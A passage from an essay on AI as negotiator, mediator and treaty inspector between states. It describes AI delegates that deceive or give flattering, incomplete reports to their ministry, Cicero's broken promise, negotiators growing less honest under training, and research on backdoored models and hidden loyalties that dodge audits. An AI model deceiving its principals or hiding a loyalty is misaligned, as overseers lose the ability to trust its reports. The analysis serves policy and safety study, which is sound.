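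People in the minority made up 29% of groups on average, and their views had that weight in the first statements but 36% after the round of criticism. This may be a good way to treat a minority of citizens, but in diplomacy a foreign ministry would learn to complain about every draft. Another possible unfairness, raised in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, is that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or other languages. A small state whose papers are in a language the model handles badly could get worse proposals for the same reason.

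The participants had little reason to lie, and the statements were not binding. Disputes where the parties want different things are a harder test. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people argued a dispute with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the novices did and suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that it also helped people find larger joint gains was only marginally significant.

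AI may be more useful before talks begin. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested a system that prepares people for mediation and found that it raised their trust and confidence about as much as human mediators did. The system was better at inferring what people wanted, with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

### Experiments with AI delegates

In 2022, researchers at Meta described in *Science* an AI called Cicero that played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and make non-binding promises. A planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Its builders had tried to make it honest,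 but Peter Park and colleagues later pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then promised England protection there.

General-purpose models now bargain without special planning software. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) had five leading models play buyer and seller against each other in 15,000 negotiations. The best one opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to reach a deal. It won the largest share of the gains and made the most deals.

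*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models information about what the other side wanted. The models understood it early and accurately, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. They often gave the other side what it valued without asking for something they valued more in return, and telling them to state each trade explicitly didn't make the agreements more efficient. Opening offers largely determined the final terms, so a human negotiator who knew this could gain a lot just by making an extreme first offer.

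More capable models seem to be better at negotiating. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared models' choices with those of an ideally rational bargainer and found that stronger models captured more of the available value and more reliably avoided contracts that would lose them money. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the same model got better prices as both buyer and seller.

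Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI negotiators affect the people they represent. In December 2025, its Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then haggled for them without asking for approval. In the version with real deals, the agents made 186 trades worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran markets that gave each person an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

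People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while people represented by Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. Telling the models to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so a weaker party probably couldn't have closed the gap that way. A treaty would get far closer scrutiny than these small trades between colleagues, but a small state with a weaker model might still be satisfied with a poor deal.

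Training delegates to win could reduce the total gain from a negotiation. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) set up a sale between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in which any price from $1 to $2 would benefit both sides. Training one agent to bargain harder made it a stronger negotiator but less honest. When the researchers trained both agents together, the seller became aggressive and did better instead of the two settling on a middle price, and the total gain fell below what the untrained agents had achieved. Two ministries that each trained their own delegate could get the same result, which is a good reason to agree on rules for delegates before the talks.

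### What differs in diplomacy

One employee in Project Deal ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned, after his agent had interviewed him for less than ten minutes. A longer interview would have solved that problem, but a government isn't one person whose preferences a delegate can learn by asking. The defence ministry may want to keep the laboratory machines that the health ministry would trade away, and the head of government may not have decided between them. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in 1988, because negotiators bargain abroad and at home at the same time. A delegate that models only the foreign ministry will bring back deals that the cabinet rejects. One that interviews every ministry could help settle the government's position, but it would also learn more about the government's quarrels than any single official knows.

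Diplomats sometimes leave a text vague on purpose. After the 1967 war, the English text of a UN Security Council resolution called for Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied", while the French text could mean all of the territories. An AI mediator built to clear up misunderstandings would have flagged the difference, and the resolution might have failed. Hidden disagreements come back later, as this one did, but vague wording can also stop a war quickly, so a good mediator would need to know when the parties want it.

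The deal must then be ratified. Woodrow Wilson helped write the Treaty of Versailles, but the US Senate refused to approve it. An AI delegate could try to predict such votes during the talks, as human negotiators do with much less time and data. It might also give the legislature its own system to explain what the government conceded. Senators could still be hard to persuade if two machines settled the text overnight without them.

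No government appears to have published a trial in which an AI negotiated for it or mediated between it and another state. The closest real cases are consultations. In 2020, UN envoys used Remesh, a platform that applies machine learning to large groups' written answers and votes, to ask hundreds of people in Yemen and Libya about their countries' peace processes. The consultations gave the envoys a wider picture of public opinion, but Remesh did not bargain with any of the armed parties.

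### Acceptable deals that always favour one side

A biased mediator could do considerable harm even if both sides preferred every deal it proposed to war. In the example from Fearon's model, state A accepts any share above 0.5 and B will let A have up to 0.7. A neutral mediator that splits the difference proposes 0.6 for A. One that leans slightly towards A proposes 0.65, and B signs because the remaining 0.35 is more than the 0.3 it expects from war. After twenty disputes of this size, B has lost the equivalent of everything at stake in one dispute, compared with what it would have received under the neutral mediator.

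B can't detect the mediator's bias from its own results. A neutral mediator would also have proposed 0.65 if A had refused anything below 0.6, and B can't check A's limit because the mediator has promised to keep it secret. B could rerun old cases with the countries' names swapped and see whether the proposals changed, although a capable model might recognise the countries from the facts. An auditor with access to both sides' limits could test for bias more reliably, but this again raises the problem of proving to rivals that a shared system is neutral.

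The bias could also prevent deals. In the sale between a buyer and a seller, the profit-seeking broker completes only a quarter of the worthwhile trades. Everyone who trades is better off, and nobody sees the trades the broker blocked. An AI mediator could cause the same loss without taking money. It or its operator might favour terms that keep the parties coming back to it.

A misaligned delegate could mislead its own ministry, because it writes the account of the talks that the ministry reads. It could report that the other side had rejected a cap of 40 machines when the delegate had never proposed one. A milder fault is more likely with current training methods. A delegate that learned to win the ministry's approval might bring back the proposal that looks most like a victory and leave out a less flattering one that was worth more. With a full record of the talks, the ministry could catch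 the false report fairly easily, but it would find the missing proposal only if someone else looked for better deals.

Human mediators have biases too. Hörner and colleagues point out that states such as the US are neither neutral nor powerless when they mediate, and other states still accept their help. But those states usually know roughly where US sympathies lie and can allow for them when they read a US proposal. B can't allow for a bias it doesn't know about in an AI mediator, and a single model used in dozens of disputes would repeat the same bias in all of them.

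## AI as treaty inspector

Treaty verification has to reveal a serious breach early enough for the other side to respond, without exposing secrets that the treaty allows a state to keep. These aims conflict because the access that reveals cheating usually reveals other things too.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion from far away, but their readings did not always distinguish it from an earthquake. An inspection of the site could help settle the question, but it also gave the inspectors a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. As Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026), no technical expert had produced either number. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept.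 They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is so rare partly because the access that reassures one state also shows it the other's weak points, which it could exploit in a later war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A missile silo is much easier to check. According to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, independent analysts using satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months.

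How quickly an inspector must detect a breach depends on what the breach achieves. A few extra missiles barely change the balance between two arsenals of 700, so a year's delay in finding them might be tolerable. But an inspector who finds a forbidden AI model only after someone has trained and copied it is too late to stop it.

### Jobs for a machine inspector

AI could help treaty inspectors by analyzing images and sensor data. Some satellites use radar, which works at night and through cloud. Software can compare the signals from two passes to show where the ground has changed, even where a vehicle has left tracks. It can flag unusual activity at a weapons store for an analyst to investigate.

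AI could also look for inconsistencies in what states declare. Treaties often require long reports, in many languages and formats. Software can compare this year's report with last year's, and with trade records, patents and scientific papers. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives examples such as a sharp change in what a country buys for work on dangerous pathogens, or a laboratory that suddenly publishes much less than usual. Neither would prove a violation, but either would justify asking the country about it. The same analysis could direct human inspectors, who can visit only a few sites a year, to the most suspicious sites.

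Confidential monitoring is the most ambitious job. In the invented treaty on laboratory machines, the AI auditor might have to report whether either state owns more than 40 machines. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies arms control, observes that laboratories are replacing paper records with digital ones, which would give the auditor more records to read, in finer detail.

Even short answers can reveal secrets. If the auditor reports that a state has no more than 40 machines, its rival learns little. But if the rival could choose a new number for each question, six yes-or-no answers could identify the exact figure from 64 possibilities. The states would therefore have to fix the questions in the treaty. Even then, Daley warns, a series of simple reports on a laboratory's computing could expose the pace of its experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later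 with better AI. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six narrow tasks, he notes, but that doesn't show that their methods would work for a whole treaty with a hostile state.

The auditor also depends on the records it receives. It might notice that a laboratory's electricity use doesn't fit its logs, but it can't read the logs of a laboratory that nobody declared. Confidential monitoring suits declared sites, while satellites and intelligence agencies have to look for hidden ones. The parties would also have to decide what the auditor does with unexpected discoveries. If the logs showed that a virus had escaped, a strict rule to report only agreed findings would prevent the auditor from disclosing it. No state appears to have tried confidential monitoring under a treaty,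 and two rivals would first have to agree on who runs the auditor.

### A hundred false alarms

Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 sites, 10 of which are violating it, and a detector classifies both violating and compliant sites correctly 99% of the time. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 violators and about 100 of the 9,990 compliant sites. Only about 10 of the roughly 110 alarms are real, so any one alarm has about a 9% chance of being right.

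The detector is much better at ruling out sites than at identifying violators. A site that it doesn't flag has about one chance in 99,000 of being a violator. Ruling out these sites could make a small number of inspections far more useful. The table shows the chance that inspectors visit at least one violator in a year if they choose sites at random from different lists. In the last column, human analysts have already dismissed 90 of the 100 false alarms and none of the real ones.

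| Visits a year | From all 10,000 sites | From the 110 alarms | From the 20 left after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 25% | 89% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 18 | 1.8% | 85% | 100% |

Without the detector, giving inspectors seven visits instead of three makes hardly any difference. If they have the detector and good analysts, three visits achieve most of what seven would. Better analysis might therefore narrow a dispute over the number of visits, like the one in 1963, although a government that sees every visit as spying would still object to three.

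Diplomats would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, because a government that made an accusation after every alarm would be wrong ten times out of eleven. The detector would raise about 100 alarms even if every state were complying, so a government that wanted to leave the treaty would always have a pretext. A real violator could defend itself by pointing out that most alarms are false.

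Making questions routine and private can limit the damage. The Georgetown article proposes notifying the accused state, with reasons, and giving it time to reply in writing before any formal consultation. The reply can be more informative than the alarm. Morić and Korda argue that on-site inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that a state's refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of cheating.

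After dozens of false alarms in a row, human reviewers might dismiss the next alarm without looking hard. They would face about 1,200 false alarms a year if the detector scanned every site monthly and made new mistakes each time. Airport security agencies deal with this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images their screeners see, and a treaty body could add invented violations to its reviewers' files.

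A second detector would help only if it made different mistakes. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless cases, each would raise 100 false alarms. Both would flag the same harmless case only about once if their mistakes were independent, but about 50 times if they had learned from the same images and shared half their mistakes.

Deliberate deception would make all these figures worse. The detector is right 99% of the time about ordinary sites, but a state that is cheating will try to make its sites unusual. If it could test disguises on a copy of the detector, and each independently had a 1% chance of working, it would have a 63% chance of finding one that worked within 100 attempts. A state could also cause false alarms on purpose until its rival stopped taking them seriously. Surprise visits, several kinds of sensor and human sources make deception harder, but a detector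 will probably do worse against a determined state than it did in testing.

### Trump's proposal for biological weapons

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would take the lead in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention bans biological weapons for nearly every country but has no standing inspection system. In 2001 the United States had refused to support a plan for one, and it had remained wary of the subject, so the announcement surprised many diplomats.

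Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025). But Fluegel reported that some experts on the convention increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes are used for both medicine and weapons. He urged diplomats to use the political opening even if AI proved to be of limited help with verification.

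The US government published no plan and submitted no working paper to the convention's meetings that December, but it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic.

The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a critical account by a long-time participant in the convention's meetings, describes what followed. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, said AI could help states fill in their reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these uses would help governments carry out the convention at home. He mentioned verification again in his last paragraph, but didn't connect it to AI. When an NGO representative asked how anyone could ensure that AI verification worked, the speakers sidestepped the question.

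AI could still make good use of the voluntary reports that members of the convention file each year on their biological activities. According to the convention's 2025 annual report, cited in the Georgetown article, 113 states filed reports but 74 of them restricted access. Software that read only the public reports would examine just the 39 most open states, so a country could attract fewer questions by publishing less.

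*How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* recommends a one-year voluntary trial in which AI would look for leads in the available reports and other public data, and states would have a clear way to respond. If the members agreed to let the software read restricted reports too, it would avoid much of the bias that comes from relying on public data. The article argues that general-purpose AI wouldn't be enough, and calls for purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit, with people overseeing them throughout.

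The convention's members are still deciding whether to start work on verification. Their draft report includes the idea of a new group to develop ways of checking compliance. By late August 2026 they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, including almost all the passages on what verification talks might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The United States had raised questions that month about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The last session is due to open on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" if it fails. AI can't substitute for an agreement on verification, because finding a suspicious laboratory doesn't give anyone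 the right to visit it.

### Counting nuclear weapons from space

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and opposes letting inspectors back in.

Three months before the treaty expired, Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposed a way to keep its limits without inspectors. The two states would go on declaring their weapons, and each would help the other check the declarations by satellite. Human analysts would use AI to find and count the weapons in the satellite images.

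| What to check | What the inspected state does | What satellites and software do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Opens the door during an agreed period | Look for a missile inside | A convincing decoy or cover |
| Bombers | Paints a code on each aircraft | Count and classify aircraft by radar, then read the codes in clear weather | Aircraft under a roof |
| Warheads on a missile | Removes the nose cover | Count the re-entry vehicles, which may carry warheads | Whether each one is real |
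| Stored warheads | Covers access roads with compacted sand or lays chains across them | Compare radar images and flag signs of traffic | A move of only a few weapons |

Until 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union kept to the limits of SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never took effect, and used satellites and other intelligence to check each other's compliance. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended New START, the US government said with "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that states can detect significant violations from a distance. The statement supports their case for large violations, but the government presumably also drew on secret intelligence. Commercial images are less reliable. In one picture of a submarine's open missile tubes, Morić and Korda could not tell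 whether the five bumps inside were missile canisters or protective seals.

AI plays a modest part in this plan, because most of the new information comes from open silo doors and painted codes. Morić and Korda illustrate that part with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which an algorithm detected and classified planes and helicopters. This is a demonstration with no measured error rate, and small error rates matter here. If the software classified each of 50 aircraft correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 50 right on only about 60% of passes. Repeated passes and the painted codes would catch many of these errors. Each government would still want to know how the software performed in snow, in poor light and against decoys before accusing the other of hiding a bomber.

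Critics had already objected to relying on satellites. NIPP (2023), a US policy institute, argued that without inspections the United States could not verify how many warheads were on Russian missiles. New START assigned no fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so the total could not be worked out by counting missiles. NIPP also argued that earlier American negotiators would not have struggled so hard to get inspections if satellites had been enough.

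Morić and Korda's plan partly solves this problem. The two states could agree to count every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, or uncover some missiles so that satellites could count the re-entry vehicles. But a fixed number would not limit how many warheads a missile actually carries. If each missile counted as four warheads but could hold ten, a state could add six to each without changing the official total.

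Morić and Korda's plan would probably detect a large build-up and miss a small one. They accept that it would at first be less likely to detect cheating than a system with inspectors. That still seems better than having no agreed limits. The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,700 warheads, and a few dozen hidden ones would not change what either arsenal can do.

### Checking an agreement on AI

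An agreement to limit AI development would be harder to inspect, because the forbidden activity can look much like ordinary business. Daley considers a US-Chinese agreement under which each side would declare any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each state has, where its data centres are, what it trains there, and perhaps how it uses the finished models.

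*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computing was used as claimed, and that no large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, went undeclared. An AI inspector could help with both tasks.

| What to check | Main evidence | What an AI inspector could add | What remains difficult |
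|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, import and stock records | Matching purchases against declared stocks | Chips bought through intermediaries |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power use, intelligence | Finding likely sites and comparing their power use with declarations | Many small sites working together |
| Training runs | Logs from chips, devices on the cables between them, power meters | Reading secret code and logs, and checking that they fit the power used | Convincing forgeries |
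| Deployment | Test results and records of which model served users | Testing a secret model and reporting only the agreed results | Knowing which tests matter |

Baker and colleagues outline six largely independent layers of verification, any of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

1. Security features built into AI chips.
2. Devices that intercept the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure things such as power use.
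4. Programmes for whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence agencies.

The technical layers need substantial research, and states could probably get around them until that research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are easier to set up, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Satellite images are only a supplement, because they can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing.

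In a 2024 report for MIRI, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest that until better tools exist, states could often compensate by granting more access, for instance by letting inspectors into data centres. More access exposes more secrets, so confidential monitoring could help most here. An AI that read the training code on the host's premises and reported only whether the run stayed below the limit would expose less than a team of foreign engineers. Ben Harack and colleagues compare several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and stress that whether states can accept an agreement may depend on whether they can check compliance. Confidential monitoring, if it worked, could therefore give states more treaties to choose from.

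An AI inspector would read the evidence from the six layers rather than add a seventh, and using one system for all of them could undo their independence. Suppose each layer independently catches a certain violation half the time. All six would miss it once in 64 cases. But if the same AI read all the evidence and overlooked that kind of violation one time in ten, the scheme would miss it about 11% of the time, roughly seven times as often. Different AI models and people should therefore read the evidence from different layers.

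Even an accurate inspector could detect a violation too late to stop it. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 100 days. If chips report monthly, analysts take three weeks to review an alarm and the accused state has 30 days to answer, 81 days could pass before anyone acts. Daley therefore argues for checks during training and rapid procedures for challenging a suspicious run.

Limits on computing also go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after two years a training run one-ninth the size of the limit would be enough to reach a capability that once required a run at the limit. Models can also gain abilities by using more computing after training, which a limit on training runs wouldn't cover.

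Daley expects attempts to fix some of these problems to worsen others. A state that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty will use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis could make this worse by allowing a rival to infer more from the same data. Opponents of a nuclear test ban used doubt in a similar way. They emphasised that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and relied on the most favourable assumptions about how easy that would be.

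Some promises may be impossible to inspect. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). To check compliance, an inspector would have to see how each army makes its decisions, which both would be very reluctant to reveal. Even then, a record that an officer pressed a button would not show whether the officer had thought about the decision.

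An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out ways to detect nuclear tests, and negotiators used their work in the 1996 treaty banning all such tests. Daley thinks an equivalent for AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises among laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists. Some unofficial work has begun. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, brought together American and Chinese researchers to examine which AI commitments the two countries could verify.

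## Whether rival states could trust the same AI system

Suppose the two states with the laboratory machines have agreed on every question the AI auditor should answer. They still have to choose the auditor, and each will distrust a model that the other had a hand in building. Before it relies on the auditor's report, each state has to believe five things:

1. The model is the one both states agreed on.
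2. It has no *hidden loyalty*, a concealed disposition to serve someone other than its stated principal.
3. It ran as specified, with the agreed instructions and nothing added.
4. The evidence it read was authentic.
5. It revealed only what the states had agreed to reveal.

One false belief is enough to ruin the arrangement. The right model, running perfectly, will clear a cheat whose staff gave it forged logs.

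### What the states could check today

Two states can easily check that they have the same model if both can access its file. A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. A hash function turns the weights into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number, so the states only have to compare fingerprints.

Trust is harder when one state keeps the model on its own servers and the other sees only the answers. Companies that sell access to AI models can save money by quietly running a cheaper version. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match the original model's. Customers can check for this by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of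 such methods, reports that this test had a median detection rate of 77% with about ten answers per prompt. Without a trusted copy, a customer can tell only whether the service has changed since the last test, so a state that was given the wrong model from the start could not detect it this way.

A host could cheat without altering the model by running the auditor on its logs fifty times and handing over the mildest report. Many checks rerun the model on the finished text and compare its internal values with those the operator recorded. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that this shows only that the model could have produced the text. The states could largely prevent this cheating by fixing the random numbers in advance, so that the model can produce only one report from the logs. Honest reruns still differ slightly from one machine to another,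 but *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to allow for these differences that already works on models with public weights.

A zero-knowledge proof would be stronger, because it can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. For models about the size of Llama 2, these proofs took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At 500 seconds a token, proving a 700-token report would take about four days. A treaty body could wait that long, but the states would want a much more capable auditor than the models in the survey's example, the largest of which had only 13 billion weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a way to prove what a commercial model ran without exposing its weights.

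Cryptography is less useful for showing that the evidence is authentic. A laboratory can publish a fingerprint of its logs every evening, which stops it from rewriting them later without being detected. But if a technician types a false entry before the fingerprint is made, the fingerprint will still match the logs. The states would need instruments that neither side can tamper with, such as the cameras and seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses at nuclear sites.

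Even an accurate report can contain hidden information. In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union check how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without learning which ones. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons realised that the digital signatures on the messages could carry hidden information, and that ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo. An AI that writes freely could hide far more. If it can choose between two equally natural wordings in twenty places, its choices could single out one item in a million. A form with five yes-or-no answers can carry only five bits, so the states should prefer a form like that to a report in free prose.

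The states would also have to stop the machine from leaking the data it reads. *Confidential computing*, a feature of recent AI chips, keeps data secret from the machine's operator while a program processes it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a secure data centre that both sides oversee. Each state would run its work at home and publish fingerprints of it, and the shared centre would later check the data against the fingerprints and the rules.

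### Why inspecting the model does not reveal its loyalties

Harack observes that both sides can read every byte of verification code, which they cannot do with a human inspector. They can also read the program that runs an AI model, but no one can tell what the model will do by reading its weights. A trainer can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

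In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that testers have no practical way to find by querying it. In some simpler kinds of model, the trainer can hide the backdoor even from someone who has the weights. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary safety training, and training the models against examples of their bad behaviour sometimes taught them to hide it better.

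Detection has improved since then. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still raise no false alarms about one time in eighteen. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

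*ToxScreen* (2026) compared four ways of recovering a planted trigger from a model's weights. The only one that succeeded ranked candidate phrases by how well they set off the hidden behaviour, and it worked wherever the backdoor was effective. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found clues without setting off the behaviour. For a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment", the method turned up phrases such as "you are now deployed", from which an inspector would know where to look.

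A hidden loyalty may not have a fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three models to favour a particular politician in certain circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Testers could question the models but not look inside them. Five standard methods never exposed the loyalty when testers did not know which politician it favoured, even if they knew what circumstances would activate it. When testers knew the politician, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts.

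Each rival state would know whom it suspects the AI auditor of serving, so it could aim its questions at that loyalty. If one question in ten exposed the loyalty, 44 independent questions would give a 99% chance of exposing it at least once. But when Lamerton and Roger made harmful examples a smaller share of the training data, the rate fell to 3% or zero. They also knew what they had planted, which helped them confirm when an answer revealed it. A state that planted a loyalty would prepare its model for the questions it expected. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with planted behaviours that include secret geopolitical loyalties, showed that models are harder to audit when they have been trained more strongly not to confess.

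Tools that read a model's internal activity can add evidence, but no current method lets a state conclude that a capable model from a rival has no hidden loyalty. Finding one would settle the question, but if inspectors find nothing, the model may have none or the rival's engineers may have hidden it too well to be detected.

### What rivals have accepted before

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked that no truck left with a missile banned by the 1987 INF Treaty. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this arrangement and its counterpart in Utah, where Soviet inspectors watched an American plant. The Americans at Votkinsk used an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which the Center for Humane Technology notes the United States had developed alone. In March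 1990 the Soviets sent missiles out unscanned during a dispute over how the inspectors would operate the machine.

Rival states have usually relied on their own inspectors to check compliance with arms-control agreements. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 31 agreements between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral agreements, 58 of the 61 mechanisms relied on the parties' own inspectors. In multilateral agreements, only 53% did, while 26% used a body that the treaty created and 21% used an existing outside organisation.

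Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of states involved. Two states can inspect each other, but hundreds cannot all do so. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. This may be why institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which follow an accusation, although they ran only 21% of all the mechanisms. The data show what states agreed to rather than what worked best, and 13 cases is a small sample. Still, a bilateral treaty that relied on one shared inspector would be unusual.

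Nuclear scientists have come closer to building a shared machine. An inspector can confirm that an object is a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed reading also reveals facts about its design. From 1996 to 2002, specialists from the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on *information barriers*, devices that take the full reading, compare it with agreed thresholds and show only a green or red light. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated one to Russian officials at Los Alamos on a real plutonium component.

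The builder of such a box could rig its lights, so in 2007 Britain and Norway began designing one together from simple parts that both could examine. Inspectors can gain further assurance by randomly choosing which identical copies to use and which to take apart.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in 2014 for checking warheads without recording their secrets. Suppose a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to a detector. The owner secretly loads the detector with a count of 700 beforehand, so a real warhead always brings the total to 1,000 and the inspector learns nothing from it. A fake that lets 450 through brings the total to 1,150. The owner prepares identical sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set to use on a warhead known to be real and which to use on the object under test, so the owner cannot adjust one set to suit a fake. Physicists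 tested the idea on metal cubes in 2016.

No nuclear treaty has used any of these devices. They also solve a simpler problem than checking an AI auditor, because they show that an object matches a reference or has a measurable property. A hash can show that an AI model matches a reference, but the two states have no reference model that both know to be loyal.

### Four ways to arrange it

| Arrangement | What each state has to trust | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
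|---|---|---|---|
| Each side runs its own AI on the same evidence | Its own engineers, and the evidence | The inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah | The two systems may disagree, and the weaker state has the weaker inspector |
| Both sides build one AI together | Its ability to notice sabotage by its partner | The British and Norwegian warhead detector | The better engineers can hide more, and both sides expose their methods |
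| A third party supplies the AI | The supplier, and its ability to resist pressure and hacking | The IAEA | Few neutral suppliers could match the leading states' models |
| Tamper-resistant hardware enforces the rules | The chip's design, the factory and the seals | Secure chips in phones and banking equipment | It cannot show that the model is loyal |

The first arrangement avoids the problem of loyalty because neither state relies on the other's model. The two states would still need to share authentic evidence and settle disagreements.

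A third-party supplier would have trouble hiring engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They still favour a new international inspectorate for a treaty with many members. An inspectorate could also host competing models instead of building its own, which would take fewer engineers. Tamper-resistant hardware could be combined with any of the other arrangements, because it controls how a model runs, whoever made it.

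### Rules inside the chip

The most developed hardware proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want it to act as the trusted third party that rival states cannot find. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through this processor.
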